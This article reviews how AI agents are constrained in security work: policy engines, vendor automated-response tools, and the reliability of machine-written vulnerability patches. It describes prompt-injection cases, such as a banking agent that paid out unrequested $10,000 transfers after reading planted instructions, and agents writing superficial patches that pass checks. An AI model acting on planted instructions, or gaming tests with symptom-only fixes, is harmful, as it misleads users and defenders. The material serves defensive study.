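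When traffic suggests an attack, ASPO's models propose some of the ten measures. Conventional code then chooses the highest-scoring combination that has no conflicting measures and stays within the gateway's limits on processing, memory, delay and energy. It also works out a safe order for switching on the measures. Another model writes this up as a plan, and a final check tests the plan against the same constraints. If the plan fails, ASPO falls back on a simple measure such as limiting the rate of traffic.

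The gate rejected 496 of 500 plans in one test and 995 of 1,000 in another, which Jamshidi and colleagues regard as proof that the limits are enforced. The results show that the gate kept invalid plans from running, but a system that always limited the traffic rate would have done almost the same thing without any models. The median decision took about 22 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the five models.

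The reasons for the rejections are mostly unknown. Only 22 failures in the first test and 40 in the second have a specific cause recorded in the logs, most often a wrong activation order. Conventional code had already computed a valid order, so the model that wrote the final plan probably introduced the error. A better design might carry out the computed plan directly. The tests replayed recorded traffic already labelled with the type of attack, and they measured whether plans met the constraints, not whether the chosen measures stopped any attacks.

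### Who writes the rules

People make the most important choices in all of these systems, even when a model drafts the rules. Yu and colleagues wrote the vocabulary from which NOMOS builds its conditions, 34 of them across three types of business. They also wrote policies for AgentDojo, which has no written policies of its own. ActGov's developers defined the record types and the safety requirements that Z3 checks. For Tether, someone must label the sensitive files and list the outside hosts that each task may contact.

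Writing the rules can take a long time. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took around five years to produce practical policies for SELinux, which controls what programs on a Linux computer may access. It is therefore attractive to have a model draft the rules, and NOMOS provides the best evidence of what goes wrong. Structural defects appeared in 37% of the 79 draft rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop. In a separate experiment, the researchers switched off the checks on the drafts, and 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules could not work at all.

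One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have continued. Conventional code can detect that kind of mistake from a list of tools, but not a rule that works and has the wrong meaning. For a telephone company, the model turned "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found this by replaying the rule against earlier conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully.

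Draft rules can also permit too much. In one set for the Slack tasks, a rule checked an argument that some of the tools it covered did not have, so it never blocked calls to those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. An automatic repair stopped all 15, but the share of tasks completed then fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Rules drafted by a stronger model still needed checking. When Yu and colleagues had a leading commercial model draft the airline rules, one rule would have blocked every action because it required authentication, which the airline had no tool for. With checks in place, the drafted rules compared well with handwritten ones. Agents completed 47.6% of the airline tasks under the small model's rules, 46.4% under the commercial model's and 42.8% under the handwritten rules.

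ActGov's results are less encouraging about removing human review. In its main test, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, people reviewed them, and the agent completed 60.0% of the AgentDyn tasks. When three other models drafted the rules without human review, the agent completed between 28.3% and 53.3%, depending on the model. Those rules were also drafted from half as many examples and in five rounds, so the lack of review may not explain the whole drop. Successful attacks remained rare in all these tests, at 0.7% or less.

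The rules also transferred poorly to unfamiliar work. When Zhang and colleagues applied ActGov's AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 60.0% to 10.0%. A company's network changes whenever the company adds a service or replaces a tool, so a defender would have to keep revising the rules or accept that the agent can do less and less.

### Harm within the rules

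A permitted action can still be the wrong one. NOMOS's banking policy allowed payments to anyone already in the account's history. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent responded to a planted instruction by paying one of these people, and the policy engine allowed the payment. In one such case with a different model, the agent sent four payments of $10,000 when the user had only asked a question. The benchmark counted none of these as successful attacks because the money did not reach the attacker. Yu and colleagues suggest a rule that ties each payment to a request for it, but they have not tested such a rule.

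Other harm depends on what a text means. If an agent added malicious code to a file it had permission to edit, Tether would record only an ordinary write. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal rule about system actions could judge 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena, so a model would have to read the content. Tether also raises false alarms because it does not interpret content. For example, a command that searches every file for a word also opens the secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

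An agent that responds to intrusions could fail in the way the banking agent did. If the rules let it disconnect any laptop after a serious alert, an attacker who can trigger false alerts can make it disconnect one laptop after another, and each disconnection would be permitted. A defender could require a second, independent sign of intrusion or cap the number of disconnections per hour. The cap would limit the damage from false alerts but also slow the response to a real attack that spreads quickly.

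## The case for customer-set limits on automated response

The right cap on disconnections differs between organisations. An accounting firm could lose five laptops for an afternoon without much trouble, while a hospital might not want software to disconnect even one machine on a ward. Security vendors therefore often let customers set such limits. The vendor supplies a set of possible responses and a model that judges alerts, and the customer decides which responses the system may carry out without anyone's approval.

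### What a model adds to a playbook

Security teams automated their responses long before language models, using playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that an alert sets off. After a suspicious login, for example, a playbook might look up the user, open a ticket and disable the account if the login came from an address on a blocklist. Vendors call the software that runs playbooks SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). Someone has to write every branch in advance, and Microsoft notes that such workflows need manual set-up and ongoing maintenance.

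A playbook can compare an address with a list, but it can't judge whether an emailed invoice is genuine. A model can try to make that judgement. It can also investigate further (for example, by checking which other machines an account logged in to), rank the alert against others and draft a response. CrowdStrike (2025), a large security vendor, argues that playbooks often fail to keep up with attackers' methods, which leaves analysts with too many escalated cases and incomplete analyses.

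The vendors' other argument is speed, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which has no product to sell, supports the premise that attackers are working faster. Its bulletin *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents in which attackers used systems built on language models to work faster and hit more targets. The bulletin also says these systems do not change the attackers' techniques. Its first recommendations are to put fewer systems on the internet, patch promptly and adopt login methods that resist phishing, so automated response is only part of the answer.

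Waiting for approval can give an attacker time to do more damage. Darktrace's *Breakdown of a multi-account compromise within Office 365* describes a customer that had set Darktrace's response tool to act only after a person confirmed. The tool detected a hijacked account but left it active. Phishing emails followed, and the attacker gained two more accounts. Darktrace thinks disabling the first account would probably have prevented this. The company sells the automatic mode and chose the example, but the customer's setting did leave the attacker free to continue.

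### Charlotte AI and "bounded autonomy"

CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI keeps the playbook and puts a model in front of it. In February 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) introduced a triage feature that works in three steps:

1. The company's Falcon platform detects something suspicious on a computer and creates an alert.
2. Charlotte AI gives the alert a priority, classifies it as a true or false positive and recommends an action.
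3. Falcon Fusion, the company's SOAR engine, can use the verdict in whatever workflow the customer has built. The workflow might add a summary to a ticket, route the case to a person or contain the computer, which means cutting it off from the network.

CrowdStrike followed with two additions in April. One suggests and answers the questions an experienced investigator would ask, such as how the attacker moved between machines, and an analyst can then ask it to investigate further. The other lets customers add a language model to a Fusion workflow, where they choose the model, write its instructions and specify its output format. In CrowdStrike's example, a workflow takes a triage verdict, determines whether company policy calls for containing the device, and writes separate reports for executives, technicians and customers.

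CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, a 2025 data sheet, defines "bounded autonomy" as users deciding "what gets automated, when, and under what conditions". Triage runs automatically on every new alert of a supported type. Containment runs automatically only if the customer has set it to, and otherwise an analyst decides. Cristian Rodriguez, a CrowdStrike executive, says in Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* that customers can also set confidence thresholds and adjust the tool's role to suit their tolerance for risk. These settings cover responses to alerts but not the vendor's own changes, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers worldwide in 2024.

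How firm the limit is depends on where the customer puts it. Software enforces the conditions in a Fusion workflow and the access controls that restrict what data and actions Charlotte AI can reach. But a model inside the workflow may fail to follow its instructions, as the airline agent in the NOMOS tests often did. CrowdStrike does not explain whether a workflow condition or the model makes the decision in its containment example. A careful customer would let the model write the reports and put the containment rule in a workflow condition.

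### What the 98% figure measures

CrowdStrike advertises that Charlotte AI's triage decisions are over 98% accurate. According to a footnote in the data sheet, this is the share of decisions that match those of Falcon Complete, the company's team of analysts who handle incidents for customers. The figure measures agreement with the analysts, so a case in which both they and the model wrongly dismissed an attack would count as a success.

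CrowdStrike tested how often the model agreed with a team of experts, but it had also trained the model on millions of that team's decisions. Learning from experts is sensible, but it makes agreement with them an easier test than agreement with outsiders or with the findings of later investigations. CrowdStrike does not state how many alerts it used for the comparison or whether it kept them out of the training data.

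The company says that triage saves the average customer more than 40 hours a week, assuming each alert takes five minutes. Forty hours is 480 alerts at that rate, so a 2% rate of disagreement would come to about ten alerts a week.

Those ten disagreements could be nearly harmless or very serious. Suppose the analysts are always right and 24 of the 480 alerts are real attacks. A program that called every alert harmless would then agree with the analysts 95% of the time. If all ten of Charlotte AI's disagreements were false alarms, it would catch every attack and raise ten unnecessary alerts. If all ten were missed attacks, it would overlook 10 of the 24, or about 42%. Agreement would be 98% in both cases, so a buyer needs separate rates for false alarms and missed attacks. CrowdStrike publishes only the combined rate.

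Bounded autonomy deals well with false alarms. If the customer's workflow only opens a ticket, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. If the workflow isolates the computer, someone loses the use of a working machine. The customer can therefore require more confidence before isolating a computer than before opening a ticket. But limits on actions do little about missed attacks, where the harm comes from doing nothing. Rodriguez acknowledges that buyers want assurance that the AI "won't suppress critical alerts". As a precaution, people could re-examine a random sample of the alerts the model dismissed.

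### Microsoft Security Copilot

Security Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams, and it includes agents for particular jobs. The agent closest to Charlotte AI's triage feature is the Security Alert Triage Agent. It began by sorting emails that employees had reported as suspicious and now, in preview, also handles some cloud and identity alerts. Microsoft also has a newer agentic system, and Holeček (2026) announced updates to it in November in *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception*.

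According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent starts automatically when a relevant alert appears. It closes an alert without asking if it judges it to be a false alarm; otherwise, it labels the alert as a real threat and leaves the incident open for an analyst. It records its reasons either way. Microsoft states in its glossary that an agent's "scoped actions" require approval from a user or administrator. Since nobody approves each closure, this approval must be the permission an administrator grants at set-up.

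For cloud and identity alerts, the agent can only read security data and manage alerts. For emails, it can also read the messages and their metadata. It has no permission to isolate a computer or disable an account. Microsoft's access-control software enforces these limits, so an instruction planted in an email could not make the agent do either.

The customer can weaken the limit by choosing the wrong identity for an agent. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with only the permissions the job requires. An administrator can instead connect an existing user account, but Microsoft warns that the agent then inherits that user's access. An agent running under a powerful administrator's account could reach far more than it needs. For agents built by other companies, Microsoft requires the customer's most privileged administrator to approve access to Microsoft data (*Setup and Manage Security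 Copilot agents*).

Analysts can also teach the triage agent about their company, though only for email. In Microsoft's example, an analyst explains that messages from a certain domain come from the company's training provider and are not phishing unless the link leads to malware. By default, the system stores such comments only for auditing. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent with one, the system turns it into a "lesson", which the agent later weighs as supporting evidence. Software controls who may add or delete lessons, but the lessons are advice to a model. A mistaken lesson could lead the agent to close alerts about real attacks, so Microsoft lets administrators review and reject lessons.

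Microsoft says that none of the six agents in an early preview took an irreversible action. The vulnerability agent, for instance, assembled a group of patches but did not install them. Another agent, which suggests changes to login policies, creates each new policy in report-only mode. An administrator starts the phased rollout, and users with read-only roles can see the suggestions but not act on them.

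The triage agent's closures are partly reversible. An analyst can reopen an alert in seconds, but only after noticing the mistake, and reopening it does not undo what the attacker did in the meantime. Microsoft's published figures do not show how often the agent closes malicious emails. Microsoft announced that the agent typically clears over 95% of reported emails and that at least nine in ten reported emails are harmless. If the agent closed 95 of 100 emails, it would have closed at least five malicious ones if exactly 90 were harmless, but possibly none if 97 were harmless.

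A separate feature of Microsoft Defender, which has run for years, does contain attacks without human approval. Microsoft says that it isolates compromised users and devices, stops ransomware in three minutes on average and contains tens of thousands of attacks a month. The company gives these actions a "99.99% confidence rating". That could be a threshold the software must reach before acting or a measured success rate, and the difference matters to anyone whose computer it isolates.

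### Microsoft's reference architecture

Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, published on the company's community site in November 2026, proposes a way to combine Security Copilot with stronger responses. Its writer, Pavan Kalyan Chilakalapalli, stresses that the design is neither a product nor an official Microsoft framework. It is a loop with five stages:

1. Collect signals from computers, accounts, networks and applications.
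2. Combine related events into one incident and establish which systems and people it affects.
3. Score the risk with a deterministic policy, using the agents' analysis as supporting evidence.
4. Carry out only a response from a permitted list, with the least privilege the risk level calls for.
5. Record the decision, any approval and the outcome.

Agents may investigate and recommend freely, but the language model cannot authorise actions, and a person must approve high-impact steps. The design assumes that logs, emails and messages from other agents may be hostile.

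Chilakalapalli's most useful warning is that missing identity logs or an outdated list of system owners at the first stage may lead an agent to give "a precise answer to the wrong question". A policy engine would not detect either problem, just as ActGov's would not detect a false record. He recommends starting with simulated data and measuring the risk of unsafe actions as well as the security benefit.

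### Blackpoint and limits set by the vendor

Blackpoint Cyber sells security monitoring to managed service providers, firms that run computer systems for other companies. In July 2026, it released an agent that responds to stolen passwords on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026). A machine-learning filter first removes noise. If the agent's confidence passes a threshold for a known attack pattern, such as a suspicious login or a suspicious new inbox rule, it suspends the account, forces a password reset and ends active sessions, all without human approval. Cases below the threshold go to one of Blackpoint's human analysts, along with the agent's reasoning.

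The limits come from Blackpoint's analysts, and the company has not announced any threshold that customers can adjust. Before letting the agent act, Blackpoint ran it alongside those analysts until its recommendations consistently matched their judgements. Software appears to enforce the threshold, although a model produces the confidence that is checked against it.

Blackpoint reports that the agent contains attacks in under two minutes on average and in as little as 21 seconds. It gives no figure for accounts suspended by mistake, and an agent that suspended accounts too readily could be just as fast. Its descriptions of the training data also differ. The press release refers to nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches, while Blackpoint Cyber's *The Clock Is Ticking*, published the same day, refers to millions of accounts and thousands of breaches.

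### A policy engine in a telecom network

One company has described its own rules in much more detail than these vendors have. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* presents a system that protects a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network. Its writer, Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the French operator Orange, names the company in a 2026 post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI*.

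A conventional anomaly detector scores the network data first, and only unusual samples reach the language models. One agent classifies the event, a second writes a rule to detect it in future and a third proposes a way to contain it. A reviewer agent then submits each proposal to a policy engine, which returns one of three verdicts: execute, reject or escalate to a person. The sample policy sets different thresholds for each type of action:

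| Action | Largest share of customer traffic it may put at risk | Lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a detection rule | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| Contain a threat | 0.2% | 0.9 |
| Change a configuration | 0.3% | 0.8 |

An action runs without human approval only if it meets both thresholds and is reversible. Proposals go to a person if they affect equipment listed as sensitive or if their confidence is too low. The policy rejects any configuration change that the reviewer has not validated. A second program, Kyverno, checks anything the agents try to deploy on Kubernetes, even after the policy engine has approved it. For example, it can block a change that fixes a connection problem by opening the network to everyone, which Berroubache describes as a common mistake by agents.

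All these limits sit outside the model, but they test some numbers that come from the agent proposing the action, namely its confidence and its estimate of the share of traffic at risk. If the agent estimates 0.1% for a containment that would affect 3%, the engine will let the action run. Software could perhaps calculate the share instead from the operator's inventory, which already records the customers that each piece of equipment serves.

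Berroubache writes that an action with too wide an effect goes to a person, but the code for the sample policy rejects it automatically. That could matter in a serious attack, when the necessary response may well be wide and an analyst would want to see the proposal.

Berroubache reports that average detection and response times each fell by about 40% compared with the operator's previous system. The agents wrote more than 80 detection rules, and the human work per rule fell from three hours to about 15 minutes. These measurements are internal and do not show how many attacks the new rules caught or how many false alarms they raised. In June 2026 CNCF described the system as still in development, "with a rollout underway", so the results may come from limited use.

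### What customers have to supply

The systems differ in who sets the limit as well as in what they do without asking.

| System | Runs unasked | Waits for a person | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte AI | Triage, and any response the customer has automated | All other responses | The customer |
| Microsoft's triage agent | Closing alerts it judges false | Any response to a real attack | Microsoft defines the job; the customer grants the permissions |
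| Microsoft's reference architecture | Permitted actions at lower risk levels | High-impact actions | The customer |
| Blackpoint's agent | Suspending accounts, resetting passwords, ending sessions | Cases below the threshold | Blackpoint |
| Orange's system | Reversible actions within both thresholds | Sensitive equipment and low-confidence proposals | Orange |

The best reason to let customers set the limits is that they know how much harm a wrong response would do. A vendor cannot tell from an alert that one old server runs the payroll. Customers can also begin cautiously and automate more as they gain confidence. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, suggests that customers record these choices in a table with one row for each workflow, showing how much autonomy the agent has, who is accountable for it and when the permission expires. The expiry date is useful because it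 forces someone to reconsider a permission after the network or the model has changed.

Customer-set limits are much less useful to a customer who cannot set them well. Berroubache underestimated how much work it takes to write useful policies, and the limits on how much traffic an action could affect took several rounds with Orange's security team. He considers such a system unsafe for any operator without engineers to maintain the policy. Many of the smaller firms that rely on managed service providers have no security engineers, and Blackpoint's fixed limits are probably safer for them than settings that nobody has time to understand.

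## Does a patch that passes the checks repair the flaw?

A project that accepts machine-written patches has less to configure than Orange did, because the build instructions, the crashing input and the functional tests usually exist already. A patch either passes or fails these checks, and systems that test patches this way assume that a passing patch has repaired the flaw. Researchers who read passing patches one at a time judged between 15% and 46% of them to be wrong or superficial, depending on the agent and on how strict the automatic checks were.

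### What two reviewers found

The highest figure comes from *SoK*, the study of the AIxCC final. The researchers tested two agents on all 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. The agents were MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent that was also one of the eight in Atlantis, and an August 2025 version of Claude Code. Each agent received a working proof of vulnerability, the sanitizer's report and the stack trace, so it did not have to find the flaw first. Each had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches per run.

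A program then built the patched project, replayed the proof of vulnerability and ran the functional tests. Two security experts examined the patches that passed. This review took about one person-week for each agent.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Of these, wrong on review | Flaws correctly repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 | 26 (45.6%) | 31 |
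| Claude Code | 53 of 63 | 20 (37.7%) | 33 |

The two agents repaired 90% and 84% of the flaws according to the automatic checks alone, but only 49% and 52% according to the reviewers, which reverses the agents' ranking. This casts doubt on the earlier result that MultiRetrieval repaired 84 of 92 flaws, because that test used only automatic checks.

The reviewers found five kinds of error:

- Some patches treated the wrong cause. When a flaw sent a program into an endless loop, agents often capped the number of repetitions and left the mistake that kept the loop going.
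- Some repairs were incomplete. In systemd and the photo-metadata library libexif, a memory-management function left behind a reference to memory that the program had already released. Agents changed the code that called the function and left the function itself as it was.
- Some patches changed what the program does. One for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at edges, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels and the patch mishandled them.
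- Some introduced a new fault. In shadowsocks-libev, an extra "break" statement meant that part of the encoding code could never run.
- Some showed a lack of specialist knowledge. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, patches confused the length that a packet reports for itself with the length that the program has verified.

Replaying a crashing input cannot reveal wrong colours or unreachable code. The functional tests could have, but they did not cover those cases. The flaws that the agents repaired correctly were mostly textbook ones, such as a missing length check, where the cause was clear from the sanitizer's report.

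MultiRetrieval ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Current models may well make fewer of these errors, but the checks that failed to catch them are still the usual ones.

### The finalists' patch accuracy

The contest systems mostly did better than the two laboratory agents, but their accuracy varied enormously.

| System | Patches counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 11 | 100% |
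| Atlantis | 37 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | 24 | 79.2% |
| BugBuster | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 23.3% |

These percentages are a poor way to rank the designs. Lacrosse's percentage is based on three patches and BugBuster's on four, and most of RoboDuck's and FuzzingBrain's errors came in bursts. *SoK* attributes Artiphishell's perfect record partly to strict filtering and partly to which challenges it happened to patch.

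The finalists' error rates also cannot be compared directly with the 38% and 46% from the laboratory. The two laboratory agents attempted all 63 flaws, whereas a finalist usually patched only flaws it had found and could hold back a doubtful patch. The contest's scoring relied mainly on replayed inputs and functional tests, so reading the patches more closely might have led to more rejections. Still, the finalists correctly repaired 16 flaws that both laboratory agents got wrong, including several where the agents made the errors listed above.

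*SoK* observes that the more accurate systems tested each patch against several proofs of vulnerability, fuzzed the patched program or had a model reconsider the patch. The researchers did not remove one technique at a time to see which mattered. A single technique may not be enough. RoboDuck tested patches against every crashing input it had, and most of its submissions were still wrong.

Wrong patches also invalidated whole bundles. Of the eight incorrect bundles that finalists submitted, seven failed because the patch did not repair the flaw.

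### P2Patch: attacking the patch again

People also write incomplete patches. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes one in plexus-utils, a library that many Java build tools use to unpack archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder chosen for it. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's path began with the path of that folder. This stopped the reported attack, but the check compared letters instead of whole folder names. If the chosen folder was called "target", a file bound for a neighbouring folder called "target_old" would pass. The maintainers fixed this more than nine years later.

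Another survey titled *SoK* (2025), on automated repair, cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective: 7% do not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduce a new one.

Iranmanesh and colleagues built P2Patch to look for gaps like the one in plexus-utils before anyone accepts the patch:

1. An attacking agent receives a description of a suspected flaw and writes a proof of vulnerability.
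2. A patching agent changes the program until that proof no longer works.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program.
4. If it succeeds, the new attack becomes a permanent test, and the patching agent tries again. There are up to four such rounds.

A conventional program, rather than either agent, decides whether an attack or a patch has succeeded. It runs each attack and records it as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, so a patch gets no credit if an attack failed only because the build broke. The program also undoes any change the attacker makes to the product's code and any change the patcher makes to the attack files. This prevents the attacker from weakening the product and the patcher from deleting the test.

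The researchers ran P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++. In 41 of the runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the first attack. It found 68 such bypasses, and in four runs it was still finding new ones in the last round allowed. With three other models, the agent got past such a patch in 31% to 47% of runs.

Iranmanesh and colleagues call 41% an upper bound on distinct bypasses. The program confirmed that each new attack worked, but no automatic check tested whether it took a new route or only disguised the old one. A patch that a disguised version of the same attack can defeat is also incomplete, so the distinction matters less to a defender than it might seem.

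To measure how much the extra rounds helped, the researchers wrote 390 more attacks by hand and hid them from both agents. The official fixes blocked 324 of them. The table shows the average share blocked per vulnerability, and a method scores zero on any vulnerability for which it produced no acceptable patch.

| Method | Attacks that the official fix blocks | Attacks that the official fix misses |
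|---|---|---|
| One repair attempt, with no attack to test against | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Repair tested against one attack | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Full P2Patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Seeing the first attack improved scores so little that the difference could be due to chance. Seeing an attack can even narrow a repair. In one case, the agent that saw an attack closed only the route that attack used, while the agent given only the description closed a broader set of routes. The later rounds produced a statistically significant gain and never lowered a score.

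Overall, P2Patch does modestly better than a single attempt. For 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities, both blocked the same share of the first group of attacks. P2Patch accepted patches for 98 vulnerabilities, but 22 of those patches failed to block at least one attack that the official fix blocks. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is small compared with the cost of an hour of a maintainer's work.

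All the figures in the table come from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. When GLM 5.2 ran the full procedure, the shares rose to 92.1% and 79.5%. Changing the model helped about as much as adding the rounds. GLM 5.2 also found more bypasses than any other model in the comparison, so the attacker is still useful with a better patching model.

LoopRepair, an older system that accepts a patch once it stops a single crashing input, did much worse against the hidden attacks. It reported patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. Of the 39 vulnerabilities that the researchers could measure, only 10 had a patch that blocked every attack the official fix blocks.

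### Why replaying known inputs is not enough

Replay gives an answer about a list of inputs, while a repair has to work for inputs that nobody has listed. Let K be the crashing inputs that a system has collected and D all the inputs that reach the defect. Replay establishes

for every x in K, the patched program does not fail

but a complete repair requires the same for every x in D, which may be vastly larger than K. A patch that recognises some feature shared by the inputs in K and rejects them will pass. In Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, the term for such tests is "complete but not sound". A patch that removes the defect passes them, but so may one that leaves the defect reachable by another route.

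Agents tend to write the second sort of patch because the crash report shows them where the program failed. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in roughly 60% of cases the developers' fix changed a function in the stack trace. *PatchBench* (2026) examines 92 harder cases, in which the fix lay outside the stack trace, and reports that 64% of the agents' patches edited a function in the trace anyway and still passed the replay.

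In one example, a programming language's compiler sometimes failed to package a function's arguments correctly. The developers fixed the compiler, whereas the agent added a check where the compiled program crashed. Programs that received badly packaged arguments but didn't crash still misbehaved, and replaying the crash could not reveal this.

Functional tests have the same limit. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, a language for websites. PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. One possible patch raises an error whenever either endpoint is not text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects the number 9.9 paired with the text "0", which PHP is meant to accept. Only the test that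 PHP's developers added with their own fix reveals this mistake.

Le and colleagues collected 112 past flaws whose fixes came with such a test. The agents could often stop the crash, but their pass rates on these tests were low and improved only slightly with newer models.

Wang and colleagues tried to get better patches by giving the agent better evidence about the cause. Their system, Kumushi, spends up to 12 hours fuzzing with variations of the crashing input to collect related crashes. It records which functions run before each crash, adds the results of conventional code analysis and scores every function. Functions rank highest if several independent kinds of evidence implicate them. The agent receives the top 20.

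The researchers compared Kumushi with OpenAI's Codex on 178 flaws in C and C++, running both on GPT-5.2. Three reviewers from a pool of eight graduate students in software security judged each surviving patch without knowing which tool had written it.

| Outcome | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the build, the replay and the project's tests | 174 | 175 |
| Also survived 12 hours of fuzzing | 153 | 152 |
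| Reviewers: repairs the root cause | 119 | 129 |
| Reviewers: treats only the symptom | 34 | 23 |

No automatic check distinguished between the two tools, but the reviewers preferred Kumushi's patches more often. On the 144 flaws where both tools had a surviving patch, they preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and rated the other 37 pairs equal. Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per flaw, compared with $0.86 for Codex.

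A patch that treats only the symptom is not always exploitable, because a check at the crash site may happen to block every route an attacker can use. The 34 and 23 are patches that experts considered superficial, and some may not be exploitable. In contrast, P2Patch produced a working attack for every bypass it counted.

### What stronger checks can add

The most direct way to catch an incomplete repair is to test the patch against several proofs of vulnerability. The AIxCC organisers did this by replaying rivals' inputs, and P2Patch does it by generating new ones. P2Patch's results suggest that a few rounds of attack are worthwhile. But the agent can test only the attacks it generates, so a failed search may mean either that the patch is complete or that the agent failed to find an attack that still works.

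Fuzzing a patched program requires no understanding of the flaw, but it misses many superficial patches. In Wang and colleagues' study, twelve hours of fuzzing eliminated 21 of Codex's patches and 23 of Kumushi's, but reviewers still found 34 and 23 superficial patches, respectively, among those that remained. Artiphishell fuzzed each patch for only five minutes. No amount of fuzzing would have revealed the wrong colours in libavif, because they set off no sanitizer.

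More functional tests could catch changes in behaviour, and a model can write them with little effort. But Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that a model that made a mistake about the flaw when writing the patch may repeat it in the test. They add that extra tests can reject good patches, especially if the tests copy incidental details of the developers' version. They cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' text, some by changing a different part of the program.

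Wu and colleagues note that when older repair programs ran many patches against the same weak tests, the wrong patches that passed outnumbered the correct ones by orders of magnitude. A program that stopped at an early patch that passed could find fewer correct repairs when its search was widened. Those ratios come from the older tools, but the danger applies to any system that, like Atlantis, keeps the first patch to pass.

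A model acting as judge can assess whether a patch fixes the cause or merely hides the crash, which a fuzzer cannot do. Three finalists used such a judge in some form. Atlantis's judge checked whether patches addressed the root cause, but about 16% of Atlantis's counted patches were still wrong. *SoK*, the AIxCC study, does not report how many bad patches these judges caught or how many good ones they rejected. Until a team has measured both for its own judge, it makes more sense to let the judge send patches back for more work, or decide which ones a person reads first, than to let it overrule a failed test.

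Human review found the errors that every automatic check had missed, so it is the best of these remedies, but it is also the slowest. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 minutes per patch. The AIxCC reviewers spent a person-week on each agent, or about 45 minutes per flaw. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects by 2 November. At 16 minutes each, reading one patch per vulnerability would take one reviewer about 34 working weeks. Reviewers can also miss errors, as happened with plexus-utils.

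### What the proofs for 123 libraries establish

A formal proof avoids the central weakness of replay because it covers every input within its stated limits. Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for ordinary software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from the company and Theorem, a formal methods firm, describe how Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz and that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

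The project began from the libraries' existing fuzzing harnesses and turned the tests into claims about all inputs at once. For each of 239 such entry points, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property as follows:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

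An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code and expect always to hold. Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it sometimes had to patch the code before a proof could succeed.

The guarantee applies only to code that the 239 entry points can reach, in test programs that do one thing at a time. It also assumes that a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system is accurate. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they do not depend on the compiler being correct. But compiling the library for another kind of processor, such as those in most servers and phones, produces a different program that would need its own proof.

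Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, about 750,000 per entry point. Before this project, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs are an ideal task for a language model because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing it, whereas a wrong patch may well pass a weak test.

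### Who decides what to prove

The remaining risk is that the proved statement does not cover everything the program should do. Requiring a proof like this for every patch would catch any incomplete repair that still allowed a crash through the same harness, including crashes that no attacker or fuzzer had found. It would not catch a patch that returned the wrong colours, or one that disabled a feature and exited cleanly. It would also miss the plexus-utils flaw, because writing a file into the wrong folder does not crash anything, so the statement "this program never crashes" could be true of the vulnerable version.

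In the October project, several groups are responsible for the statement. The people who wrote the harnesses determined which code the proofs cover, and the programmers who wrote the assertions determined which conditions must hold. Anthropic and Theorem are responsible for the definition of a normal exit and for the models of the processor and operating system.

Theorem's *lf-lean*, an earlier project on translating between two proof languages, proposes a way to keep the human effort in this work roughly constant however much code the machines verify. People write a "specification generator" once, and it produces the statement to prove for each new task. A mistake in the generator would reappear in every statement it produces, but people would have only one generator to review.

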